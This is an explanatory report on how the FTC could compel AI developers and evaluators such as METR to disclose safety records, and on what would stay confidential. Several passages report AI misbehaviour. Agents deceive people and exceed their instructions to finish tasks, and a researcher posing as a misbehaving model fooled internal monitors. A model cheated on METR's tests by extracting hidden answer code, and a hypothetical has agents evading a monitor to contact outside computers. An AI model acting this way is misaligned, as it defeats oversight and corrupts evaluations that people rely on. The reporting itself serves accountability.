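| Order | Witness | Best source on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Former employee | Informal practices, old disputes and where to find records | May be out of date or hold a grudge |
| 2 | Evaluation engineer | What happened in a test and who heard about it | May not know why managers went ahead |
| 3 | Safety lead | What went into the system card and which warnings went to executives | May be defending a personal decision |
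| 4 | Chief executive | Final decisions and what the board was told | May have seen only summaries |

A former employee is a good first witness because investigators can use the answers to improve their document requests, and the company's lawyers will not usually be in the room. At a Senate hearing in September 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that all four witnesses had helped develop AI for Meta, Google or OpenAI and had seen "firsthand" how the companies handled safety (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). One of them, William Saunders, said that for long periods he and hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models. This claim is specific enough for investigators to check against access logs.

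If the FTC sues, it may need to call a former employee to testify again. The federal rules of evidence generally let the FTC use a current employee's statement about their work against the company, but they do not extend this to a former employee's statement. The company also had no chance to question the witness at the FTC's private hearing.

Examiners should question the engineer before the safety lead, so that they know which warnings existed before they ask someone who received them. The chief executive should normally come last, because an executive can easily deny that anyone raised a concern if examiners don't yet have the message that raised it.

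Questioning the chief executive before other witnesses gives the company less time to work out a common account, and later witnesses can contradict the executive's version. But an executive questioned early is likely to answer many questions by promising to check, and the FTC may struggle to get a second hearing. When several people attended the same meeting, questioning them within a day or two of each other is a better protection against coordinated answers. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives only 12 days after it sent the company its CID, but it has not published the hearing dates, so the executives may still testify after other witnesses.

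Companies often object to having their chief executive questioned, saying that he or she is too busy or knows nothing that others don't. Amazon made this kind of objection in 2022, when FTC staff wanted to question its founder, Jeff Bezos, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, about how customers joined and left its Prime subscription service. The commissioners refused to excuse them. An AI developer's chief executive would probably have even less chance of being excused from questions about a launch he or she had personally approved.

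### False answers, silence and confidentiality agreements

A witness who knowingly lies under oath about something that matters to the inquiry can go to prison for up to five years for perjury. A separate federal law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, sets the same maximum for most false statements to federal officials, including those made in an informal interview without an oath. The FTC cannot bring these criminal cases and would have to refer them to the Justice Department. Prosecutors must prove that the witness knew the answer was false, so "I don't recall" is a fairly safe answer unless a recent message shows that the witness did remember.

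A misleading answer can also be legal. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one, but didn't mention his own. The Supreme Court threw out his perjury conviction because his answer was literally true, and said it was the questioner's job to press for a direct reply. If an FTC examiner asks whether an executive saw a warning and the executive replies that "the safety team handled those", the examiner has to repeat the question.

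The Fifth Amendment lets individuals refuse to give answers that could help convict them of a crime, but not answers that would expose them only to embarrassment, dismissal or a civil lawsuit. The risk of prosecution has become less remote since Arizona opened its criminal investigation of AI companies. A company has no right to refuse on this ground, and under *United States v. Kordel* (1970) it must find a representative who can answer for it without incriminating themselves.

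If an important witness stays silent, senior FTC staff can ask the Attorney General to approve an order that requires answers in exchange for immunity. Prosecutors cannot use those answers, or evidence they lead to, against the witness, except in a prosecution for lying. The protection also applies in state courts, so an order for an OpenAI engineer could make it harder for Arizona to prosecute that engineer. Without immunity the witness can stay silent, but a court in a later civil case may count that silence against a defendant.

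A confidentiality agreement is as weak a reason for refusing to testify as it is for withholding documents. This matters for former AI staff. In 2024 OpenAI admitted that it had threatened in its exit paperwork to cancel departing employees' vested equity unless they agreed to stay silent, and it released them from promises not to criticise the company. Someone still bound by an agreement may prefer a CID to an informal call, because a legal order is a much better defence if the company later sues. The witness must still protect the company's privileged legal advice.

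### Questioning a safety lead about one claim

Putting witnesses under oath is of little help when the question asks them for a promise. On 5 October 2026 the speaker of New York's City Council, Julie Menin, asked sworn representatives of four developers to commit not to release a model that failed an internal test or an outside evaluation. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer replied that the company would not release models it did not consider safe, according to ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026). Her answer left OpenAI to decide what was safe. It would have been harder to answer with a general assurance if Menin had asked about the last model that failed a test and what the company did next.

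In a hypothetical case, a system card published on 1 June includes the sentence, "We found no attempts by the model to leave its test environment." An FTC examiner has heard from the evaluation engineer and is now questioning the safety lead.

| Question | Safety lead's answer | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved this sentence? | "I did, on 28 May." | What she knew on that date |
| What had you read? | "A two-page summary of 4,000 runs." | Whether the summary was complete |
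| Which runs did it leave out? | "About 200 that had crashed." | Whether anyone had checked those |
| Who checked them? | "One engineer looked at some." | What the engineer found |
| What did the engineer tell you before 28 May? | "On a call on 26 May he said two looked odd." | Why she approved the sentence anyway |
| Why did you approve it? | "I thought they were network faults, and we had a launch date." | What supported that belief, and who set the date |

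The examiner asks about the safety lead's approval first and learns that she relied on a summary, that the summary omitted some runs and that she heard a warning about two of them. If the examiner had first asked whether the card was accurate, the safety lead could have sincerely said yes. The engineer has already described the call, so the examiner can also tell whether the safety lead is being candid about it.

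Her explanation may still be right. If the two transcripts show only network faults, the published sentence could be true, though the company would have to explain why it had not checked the other crashed runs. If they show the model trying to reach outside computers, the sentence was false, and the transcripts alone could establish that. But only the people on the call could say that the safety lead had heard a warning two days before she approved the claim.

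## What evaluators such as METR can and cannot be required to disclose

Early in 2026 Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. It then reported publicly that none of them believed the model met that threshold. While METR was reviewing the risk report that contained this claim, Anthropic told it privately that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) called the published claim inaccurate, and METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

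FTC staff would want correspondence like this because it would let them compare a developer's public claim with its private account. They could ask the developer for it, and might also be able to get it from the evaluator, depending on what the evaluator kept and which legal protections apply.

### What METR keeps and what it only sees

METR's files on a developer are likely to include:

- contracts, including nondisclosure agreements and the terms on which the developer reviews METR's drafts
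- private reports, which contain METR's unredacted findings and go only to the developer
- unredacted drafts of the developer's own reports, one of which had five passages that Anthropic removed before publication
- the developer's answers to METR's questionnaires
- METR's test tasks, and transcripts of models attempting them
- correspondence, including arguments about redactions and messages in a Slack channel that METR shared with Anthropic's staff

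For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both a redacted and an unredacted draft. An investigator who obtained both could easily compare them to see what the company had chosen to redact.

The questionnaire answers matter because METR often has to take them on trust. When it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, OpenAI assured it that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's abilities and that OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. A false assurance to METR would not by itself deceive a consumer, but it could become part of a deception case if OpenAI used METR's findings to reassure customers.

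A badly worded demand could miss much of this material. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and its staff avoid naming the developer even when everyone in the conversation knows who it is (METR, 2026). A request for every message that mentions OpenAI would not cover those conversations, so FTC staff should ask for the list of codenames first. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's output, which also narrows the list of people to question.

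A CID covers records in the recipient's possession, custody or control. The federal appeals court that covers California defined control in *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999) as the legal right to obtain a document on demand. If METR's researchers read a transcript on OpenAI's premises and took no copy, METR has no such right, and the FTC would have to get the transcript from OpenAI. The researchers would still have to testify about what they remembered, and METR would have to hand over any notes they took away.

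Nondisclosure agreements often require the recipient to return or destroy confidential material when the work ends. METR has known since 30 September that the FTC is interested in its work, so METR would be unwise to destroy anything relevant now, even if its contracts require it.

### The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026

METR's largest known set of private findings comes from a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR published the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) in May. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that negotiated the agreements, says the report is more than 300 pages long.

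METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote each company a private report, the companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

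The researchers organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, they used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. To assess motive, they collected incidents in which agents had deceived people or exceeded their instructions, including some that the companies had reported to METR privately. They found that agents facing hard tasks routinely did this to finish the task or appear to finish it, but they knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

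Some of the evidence on opportunity came from inside Anthropic. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent several weeks there playing a misbehaving model and trying to get past the company's monitoring software. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors did not cover the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR thought they would have caught the plan almost immediately with that access. A real model has to do much of that planning in its chain of thought, which a monitor can read.

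METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not to make it survive a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. They had two other kinds of control:

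- A company could leave without any public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information.
- A company could redact or anonymise its non-public information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

Because of the first term, the public cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. In its redaction summary statement, METR reported no important removals beyond those noted in the text, but it acknowledged that companies had removed some interesting supporting details.

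METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with developers had influenced the design of the pilot and some later decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. METR stood by its conclusions but said future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure.

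Regulators could use a civil investigative demand (CID) to obtain the four private reports, the removed details and any record of a company that left. A CID could also show whether METR's threshold for contesting redactions was as reasonable as METR believes. The omitted claims would be less useful, since METR did not think the evidence for them was solid.

### Who could block publication

Approval rights existed before the pilot and did not disappear after it. The table compares five of METR's arrangements.

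| Published | Subject | What METR received | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | Model access, reasoning text, assurances | OpenAI's approval required |
| May 2026 | Anthropic's February risk report | Internal review, survey questions, answers to METR's questions | Redaction and a general veto |
| May 2026 | Frontier Risk Report (four developers) | Internal models, raw chains of thought, data on use and monitoring | Redaction and silent exit, but no veto |
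| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Two versions of the model, raw chains of thought, questionnaire answers | OpenAI's approval required |
| November 2026 | Pace of Anthropic's research | Training data and metrics, scores of unreleased models, about 15 interviews | Redaction of any non-public information |

A developer may have the right to block publication and not use it. In its May review, METR found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion, partly because the lowest risk an employee could choose in the survey was "<50%". METR agreed with the conclusion only because it had other evidence. Anthropic still allowed the review to appear and removed nothing from it. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders might at least have noticed if Anthropic had blocked it.

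In its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) described an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information. METR said it had changed no conclusions because of this check. But OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

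Redactions for METR's earlier GPT-5 evaluation seem to have been modest. Lucas Sato, answering for METR on an online forum, said they covered details of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report, and that none had affected METR's conclusions.

### The redactions of November 2026

Anthropic removed far more from METR's study of how quickly the company was improving its models. METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that progress was about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR thought Anthropic's use of AI in its own research probably caused most of the increase.

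METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers what kind of access it had, that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether its findings depended on that material, but it could not force Anthropic to include the material in the public version. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to trust its judgement more than was ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

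Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That danger is real if the redacted passages explain which research methods worked, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator, which can read them without publishing them.

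The FTC might struggle to show that these pages are relevant to consumer protection, because Anthropic makes no promises to its customers about the speed of research. California's attorney general and Congress would have better claims. The attorney general could investigate whether Anthropic was complying with its safety policy, since state law now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought, from reading the report and the policy, that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Congress could ask for the full report without suspecting any violation, and thezvi supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

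### Whether a nonprofit must answer the FTC

The FTC would have a hard time suing METR for unfair or deceptive practices. It can sue a "corporation" for such practices, but 15 U.S.C. 44 defines that word as a company or association organised to carry on business for its own profit or that of its members. METR's *Privacy Notice* describes it as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware with 501(c)(3) status, the federal tax exemption for charities. That status alone does not bar a suit. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court let the agency act against a nonprofit association that brought substantial economic benefits to its members, who were dentists in business. METR, however, is a research charity, and according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, it relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations.

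The rule for witnesses is different, because the recipient of a CID need not be a suspect. Section 20 of the FTC Act (15 U.S.C. 57b-1) allows the FTC to send a CID to any "person", which it defines to include any corporation, association "or other legal entity". METR might argue that "corporation" keeps its narrower meaning here, but it would still be a legal entity, so an argument based only on its nonprofit status would probably fail.

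Courts are also reluctant to decide the limits of an agency's authority before it has finished investigating. In *FTC v. Ken Roberts* (2001), companies that sold investment courses argued that other agencies, not the FTC, regulated them. A federal appeals court enforced the CIDs anyway because it was not obvious that the FTC lacked authority.

METR would have a better argument against a 6(b) order than against a CID. Section 6(b) covers "persons, partnerships, and corporations" and does not add "other legal entity", so a nonprofit can argue that Congress left nonprofits out. A CID is therefore safer for the FTC, though nobody appears to have tested either in court against an AI evaluator.

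### Nondisclosure agreements and notice to the developer

A nondisclosure agreement does not excuse METR or a former employee from answering a valid civil investigative demand (CID). In *EEOC v. Astra* (1996), a federal appeals court refused to enforce settlement terms that stopped employees from talking to the agency that investigates job discrimination.

METR's nondisclosure agreement with OpenAI matters more if FTC staff ask for help informally than if they issue a legal order. METR could breach the agreement by answering an informal request, and OpenAI could sue or stop working with it. Nondisclosure agreements usually make an exception for legal orders, so an evaluator that wants to cooperate may prefer to receive an order. Federal trade secret law (18 U.S.C. 1833) also protects individuals who disclose a secret to an official in confidence, solely to report or help investigate a suspected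 violation of law. This would protect a METR researcher more clearly than METR itself.

The FTC has no general duty to tell the developer that it has asked METR for records. In *SEC v. Jerry T. O'Brien* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the SEC did not have to notify the people it was investigating when it subpoenaed third parties, partly because notice could help them interfere with the inquiry. The FTC can also ask a court to order the recipient to keep a demand secret, initially for 60 days, if disclosure might lead someone to destroy evidence or otherwise endanger the investigation.

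Without such an order, METR can tell the developer about the demand, and its contract may require it to. The exact terms are not public, but a standard clause would require prompt notice so that the developer could seek protection for its secrets. The developer could then ask METR to negotiate a narrower demand, or go to court itself.

METR would have trouble claiming attorney-client privilege. A company usually loses that privilege when it shares a document with an outsider. *United States v. Kovel* (1961) made an exception for an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's affairs, but METR tests the developer's claims rather than helping the developer's lawyers. If OpenAI had given METR an internal legal memo, the FTC could argue that OpenAI had lost the privilege for its own copy as well.

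### Whether researchers have a privilege

METR could ask a court to protect it as a researcher. Its best precedent is *Cusumano v. Microsoft* (1998). Two business school professors, Michael Cusumano and David Yoffie, had promised confidentiality to more than 40 current and former Netscape employees they interviewed for a book. Microsoft, Netscape's rival in web browsers, subpoenaed the professors' notes, tapes and transcripts to defend itself against the government's antitrust case.

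A federal appeals court in Boston treated the professors much like journalists and weighed Microsoft's need for the material against the damage disclosure would do to their research. Sources would be less willing to talk if a court could order researchers to hand over the tapes. Microsoft could question Netscape's employees itself, so the court refused to make the professors turn over the material.

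METR's position is similar in some ways to that of the researchers in *Cusumano*. It gathers confidential information to inform the public, and the developer often has the same information. If the FTC wanted a document that OpenAI had written and given to METR, the reasoning in *Cusumano* would direct the agency to OpenAI first. That reasoning would protect METR less if the FTC wanted METR's own transcripts or its record of a request that OpenAI had refused, because the agency might need those to check whether OpenAI's production was complete.

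The decision does not bind courts in California, where precedent is less favorable to scholars. In 1993 the federal appeals court there ruled against Rik Scarce, a doctoral student who had studied radical animal rights activists and refused to answer a grand jury's questions about a break-in. He spent about five months in jail. The same court ruled that year, in *Shoen v. Shoen*, that an investigative book author could claim a journalist's protection. METR would therefore do better to present itself as a publisher than as a scholar.

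A government agency's demand is also harder to resist than one from a company seeking evidence for its own defence. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), a professor refused tenure alleged discrimination, and the EEOC subpoenaed her confidential peer reviews. The university argued that reviewers would be less candid if the government could read their letters. The Supreme Court ordered it to comply, called the harm to academic freedom speculative, and declined to create a privilege that Congress had not enacted.

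Federal courts agree that researchers have no absolute privilege. Whether an AI evaluator has a limited privilege against an FTC demand is an open question. METR could more easily persuade a judge to narrow a broad request than to block a specific one.

### What no order can produce

Some of what METR learns is never written down. In 2025, Anthropic answered some of METR's questions orally. If nobody took notes, FTC staff can only ask the people who were there, who may by now remember the conclusion better than the exact words.

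METR also cannot hand over what a developer never showed it. In METR's study of Anthropic's research, the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant data in a few cases. A CID to METR could reveal what METR had asked for and the reason Anthropic gave for refusing. The FTC would then know what to demand from Anthropic, which may be the most practical use of an evaluator's correspondence.

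The FTC also cannot order METR or OpenAI to run a new experiment. It could hire METR as an expert, but METR could decline. METR would have good reason to, since developers would hesitate to show their internal models to an organisation helping to build a case against them.

An evaluator's private report to a developer would be easier to use in court as evidence of what the developer knew than as evidence of what happened. METR's judgement that agents "plausibly" had the means for a small rogue deployment would not establish that any agent had started one. To prove what happened, the FTC would normally need a witness whom the developer could question, because a court treats an out-of-court report offered for that purpose as hearsay. But if METR had warned a company in March that its monitors were easy to fool, and the company told customers in April that they were reliable, the warning would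 matter even if METR turned out to be wrong.

Even a measurement can depend heavily on judgement. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR got about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered none of the figures robust. An investigator with only the headline number could badly misread it, but another expert could use the transcripts to repeat the calculation under each rule for handling cheating.

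### Why secret test tasks need protection

A test of what a model can do is much less useful if the model was trained on the answers. Developers train models on text from the internet, so if METR's tasks became public in a court filing, a later model might reproduce a memorized solution and appear more capable than it was. A developer could also use the tasks to train a model to fail tests for dangerous abilities, though at serious legal risk. In both cases the evaluator might not be able to tell that the score was wrong.

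Replacing the tasks takes a lot of work. For its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used about 170 tasks and estimated how long each would take a person, mostly by paying people to do them. A new set would also make new models harder to compare with old ones.

Partial leaks can also do damage. During the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer to one task, and in another it found a way to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR could catch this because it had the transcripts of the runs, but it could not catch a model that had learned the answer months earlier.

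The greatest difficulty would come if the FTC sued a developer such as OpenAI. A defendant is entitled to see the evidence against it, so OpenAI could ask for the tasks that METR uses to test OpenAI's models. Judges often let only outside lawyers and experts see such material. The tasks are already not fully secret, because a model running on a developer's servers has to receive them there, and METR relies on the developer not to train on them.

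FTC staff can avoid most of the risk by asking for less. They could inspect tasks at METR's office, accept descriptions of most of them, and take the full text only for runs that matter to the case. If the question is whether a developer received a warning, staff may not need the tasks at all.

### Government and commercial evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, and developers give it access voluntarily. Sovereign immunity would probably prevent the FTC from compelling it to disclose information. The FTC could ask Britain for help, but Britain could refuse or set conditions. METR says it also works with the institute, so it may have copies of some shared work in California. The FTC might be able to demand those copies, but doing so would risk a quarrel with an allied government.

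In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with its predecessor in 2024. The FTC has a different route to CAISI's records under 15 U.S.C. 48, which requires government departments to give the FTC what they hold on a company subject to the FTC Act when the president directs them to. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without legal authority, but a presidential direction under section 48 should supply that authority.

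If a developer shares a dangerous test result with CAISI, there is therefore some risk that the FTC will get the result without a CID. That risk depends more on the president's priorities than on any court, and the developer may never learn about the transfer.

Irregular sells security testing of AI models to developers. The FTC can send it a CID and, because it is a for-profit business, could also sue it if it deceived consumers itself. Its clients might try to protect its reports from disclosure by having their lawyers hire it, as companies do after data breaches. METR receives free access and tokens from developers, as its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges. Both kinds of evaluator need developers' cooperation, but a commercial firm also loses income when it loses a client.

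METR can evaluate a model without the developer's cooperation only if the model is already available. Of the 15 model evaluations it lists, three had no company involvement, and all three were of Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

### Auditor duties in Illinois and California

State legislators have begun to treat outside evaluation as a job with legal duties. Illinois SB 315 provides for independent audits of large AI developers. California AB 1405, as amended in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, give the client a report of their findings and methods, and avoid conflicts of interest. The public could report misconduct by an enrolled auditor, and the auditor could not stop its employees from doing so.

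Neither approach automatically gives the public an unredacted audit. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further in giving the state access to one. It would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year, publish a redacted report and show the attorney general the full version on request. It would also have penalised an auditor for knowingly making a material misrepresentation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

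Unlike METR, an auditor required by law does not need the developer's goodwill to exist. A developer could still choose a friendly auditor, as companies have done for their financial accounts. But it could not end the audit because it disliked the findings, and a regulator would know which report to ask for.

### Whether developers would share less

The strongest argument against demanding METR's records is that developers give METR access voluntarily. Anthropic gave a METR researcher access to internal systems for weeks, and four companies let METR read their best models' raw reasoning. Lawyers at those companies would be more cautious about offering such access if everything METR learned could end up in an FTC case. They could allow viewing only on company premises, forbid notes or insist on oral reports. The FTC would get one set of documents, but later evaluators would be able to learn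 less.

METR takes this danger seriously. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that the danger influenced the drafting of the Hugging Face report, and the silent exit in the pilot was a similar concession. METR might also write its private reports more cautiously, as companies do with their own incident reports, and leave out a worrying hunch that could have led a developer to fix something.

There is little evidence so far that the FTC's interest has had this effect. The agency named METR in connection with its inquiry on 30 September, while METR was still working at Anthropic. The work continued for another month, and METR published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic's heavy redactions could be a sign of caution, but McCandlish attributed them to competition and safety, not the investigation. Still, one project that was already under way is a poor guide to what companies will agree to next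 year.

Developers have their own reasons to keep inviting evaluators. Customers, investors and governments trust an outside opinion more than a company's praise of itself. Anthropic has promised to host embedded evaluators as part of its call to slow the industry down, and abandoning that promise because a regulator had asked for documents would embarrass the company.

The argument for compelling disclosure is that voluntary evaluation lets the developer control what evaluators disclose. METR found the November evidence persuasive enough to change its view of the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic removed most of it. In the spring, METR held back unflattering claims partly to preserve its relationships. A civil investigative demand would let METR tell the FTC what it had seen without anyone's permission, and the developer could hardly blame it for complying. But the nondisclosure agreement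 would still stop METR from telling the public.

FTC staff can demand the private report, the developer's questionnaire answers and its redaction requests from the developer, which already has them, without involving METR. A later request to METR could then cover only what METR alone can supply: its notes, its record of refused requests, and its copy of any document that seems to be missing from the developer's production. Evaluators would lose less trust this way than if the FTC demanded all of METR's files on AI companies, and the narrower request would be easier to defend if METR claimed a researcher's privilege.

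It would not remove the danger completely, because a company can still deny evaluators access next time to avoid creating a private report that the FTC could find. Only a legal right of access for evaluators would prevent this, and METR currently has no such right.

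## Who gets to see what was produced

A civil investigative demand can give the FTC findings that a developer would not let an evaluator publish, but the public may still never see them. Federal law requires the FTC to keep most of what it collects confidential. Some of the material can leave the agency, for example through a lawsuit or a request from Congress, and each route has its own rules.

### What the FTC must keep confidential

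Under Section 21 of the FTC Act, a custodian at the agency holds the documents, written answers and testimony that the FTC obtains by legal order while investigating a possible violation. Outsiders generally cannot examine this material without the consent of whoever produced it. However, FTC rules in the Code of Federal Regulations let the agency share it with consultants it hires, if they agree in writing not to disclose it. The agency could therefore have outside experts read agent transcripts.

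The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, but whatever a company produces under a civil investigative demand is exempt, and so is anything it hands over voluntarily in place of one. The exemption covers whole documents, not just the trade secrets in them.

These rules bind the FTC, not the company. OpenAI and Anthropic could normally publish their own CIDs and answers whenever they liked.

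The company can ask in writing for its documents back when a case ends, or if the FTC hasn't brought one within a reasonable time after examining the material. The FTC keeps the copies it has made, except in extraordinary circumstances. Staff then decide which copies the agency must preserve under federal records law, and dispose of the rest.

Section 6(f) of the FTC Act lets the FTC make information public when that serves the public interest, but not trade secrets or confidential commercial or financial information. Courts have read "commercial" broadly. In *Public Citizen v. FDA* (1983), a federal appeals court held that manufacturers' safety data on artificial eye lenses were commercial because the companies needed the data to get permission to sell the lenses. The case concerned a freedom-of-information exemption with nearly the same wording as section 6(f). A developer could make a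 similar argument about the tests it uses to decide whether to release a model.

When the FTC conducts a 6(b) study without looking for violations, the answers it receives get somewhat less protection. The company has to mark them confidential. If the FTC decides that a marked document contains no trade secret or confidential business information, it can release the document after giving at least 10 days' notice. The company can sue to stop the release, and the FTC must wait for the court to rule on any request for a stay.

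### How material leaves the agency

| Route | Who decides | What stays hidden | Warning to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing with other law enforcers | Usually the FTC's general counsel or a liaison officer | Everything, from the public; the other agency must promise confidentiality | A copy of the promise when the FTC grants the request, unless the other agency objects |
| Request from a congressional committee | The commissioners, who cannot cite section 21 to refuse | Whatever the committee chooses not to publish | Notice of the request, but no right to block it |
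| Petition to quash | The company, by filing it | Parts the general counsel accepts as confidential | None needed |
| Complaint | The commissioners; a judge rules on secrecy | Confidential business information, if the judge agrees | A chance to seek a protective order first |
| Consent order | The commissioners and the company, plus a judge if the case is in court | The evidence behind the settlement, mostly | The company negotiates the text |
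| 6(b) report | The commissioners | Trade secrets and confidential business information | At least 10 days before release of a document marked confidential |
| Court exhibit | The judge | Whatever the judge seals | A chance to ask for sealing |
| Leak | The person who leaks | Whatever that person leaves out | None |

Arizona's prosecutors and California's attorney general could ask the FTC for its copies of OpenAI's records. They would have to certify that they would keep the records confidential and use them only for law enforcement. Arizona could also ask the FTC not to tell OpenAI about the request, so the company might not know that a criminal investigator had its transcripts.

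The European Commission would find it harder to get material from the FTC. The FTC can share consumer protection material with foreign agencies, but mainly for cases about fraud, deception or practices similar to those US consumer law prohibits. A claim that a developer failed to assess systemic risk under the EU AI Act might not qualify. In 2020 Congress extended this power only until 30 September 2027.

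It is also unclear whether the White House task force on AI counts as a law enforcement agency. If it does not, the FTC could not give the task force CID documents without the company's consent. However, Ferguson co-chairs the task force and could read the documents before attending its meetings.

Congress has much stronger rights. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), a federal appeals court refused to stop the FTC from giving a House subcommittee an oil company's confidential data on its natural gas reserves. A committee that receives such material can publish it, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over their legislative work. From January 2027, a Democratic committee chair could ask the FTC for OpenAI's records instead of sending OpenAI a subpoena. A member of Congress acting alone has no such right. The FTC might resist a committee's request on other grounds, such as harm to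 an open investigation. The committee would then have to subpoena the agency.

A company that petitions to quash a CID must explain which parts of the petition are confidential and file a redacted version for the public. If it does not, the FTC rejects the petition and does not pause the deadline for producing records.

A legal complaint can reveal what internal records contain without reproducing them. In October 2026 the FTC and 20 states sued Dollar General, a discount retailer, for charging more at the till than the shelf price. According to Arnold & Porter's *The FTC Ramps Up Its Pricing-Related Inquiries* (2026), the complaint cited at least 29,265 customer complaints and said that the company's internal audits had confirmed the problem. Readers learned what the audits had allegedly found but could not check the audits themselves.

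The FTC may also have to redact a complaint at first. When the agency and 17 states brought an antitrust case against Amazon in September 2023, the public version of the complaint was heavily redacted. A fuller version released that November alleged that a secret pricing algorithm called Project Nessie had earned Amazon more than $1 billion.

Reports from 6(b) studies reveal less about individual companies. In 2025, FTC staff published summaries from a study of eight firms that sell pricing tools (National Law Review, *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders*, 2026). Staff used hypothetical examples to protect the firms' secrets. A report on AI developers written this way could describe common weaknesses in their safeguards, but customers could not learn from it which developers had them.

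An FTC employee who leaks information can face up to a year in prison and a $5,000 fine. That penalty does not apply to a developer's employees, who could also have been the source of the first description of the October civil investigative demands.

### One failed test, three endings

Suppose a developer's website tells business customers that its monitor stops agents from contacting outside computers. An internal report dated 2 April describes a test in which the monitor missed 18 of 60 attempts by agents to do so. The developer leaves the claim up, and the FTC obtains the report with a civil investigative demand (CID).

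The FTC might close the case because the developer had fixed the monitor or because few customers had relied on the claim. If staff wrote a closing letter, it would normally go on the public record, but these letters are usually short, and this one probably wouldn't mention the 18 failures. Without a letter, the public might not know the investigation had ended. A freedom-of-information request for the test report would fail. The developer could truthfully tell customers that the FTC had investigated and taken no action, and the customers would have no way to learn why.

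If the developer settled, the public would see a complaint and an order. The complaint might give the 18 out of 60 figure, or only state that the developer's own tests contradicted its claim. The developer can negotiate that wording, and companies usually settle without admitting the allegations. The report would stay in the FTC's files. The FTC normally takes public comments on an administrative settlement for 30 days before making it final. A settlement in court needs a judge's approval, as with the proposed order against the car dealer Stream Auto Outlet, described in Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates (November 9 – 13, 2026)*.

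If the case went to trial, the report could become an exhibit. The federal appeals court that covers California held in *Kamakana v. Honolulu* (2006) that a party needs "compelling reasons" to seal documents attached to a motion that could decide a case. The developer could probably keep the monitor's design secret, but would have more trouble hiding the number of failures. The public would also hear the developer's defence, which might be that a second test on 20 April found no failures, or that the 18 attempts used a type of connection that customers' agents never have.

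A trial would give the public the fullest account, but it could take years. The FTC brought its antitrust case against Facebook in December 2020, and the trial began in April 2025. And most lawsuits end before trial, so the report might never become public.

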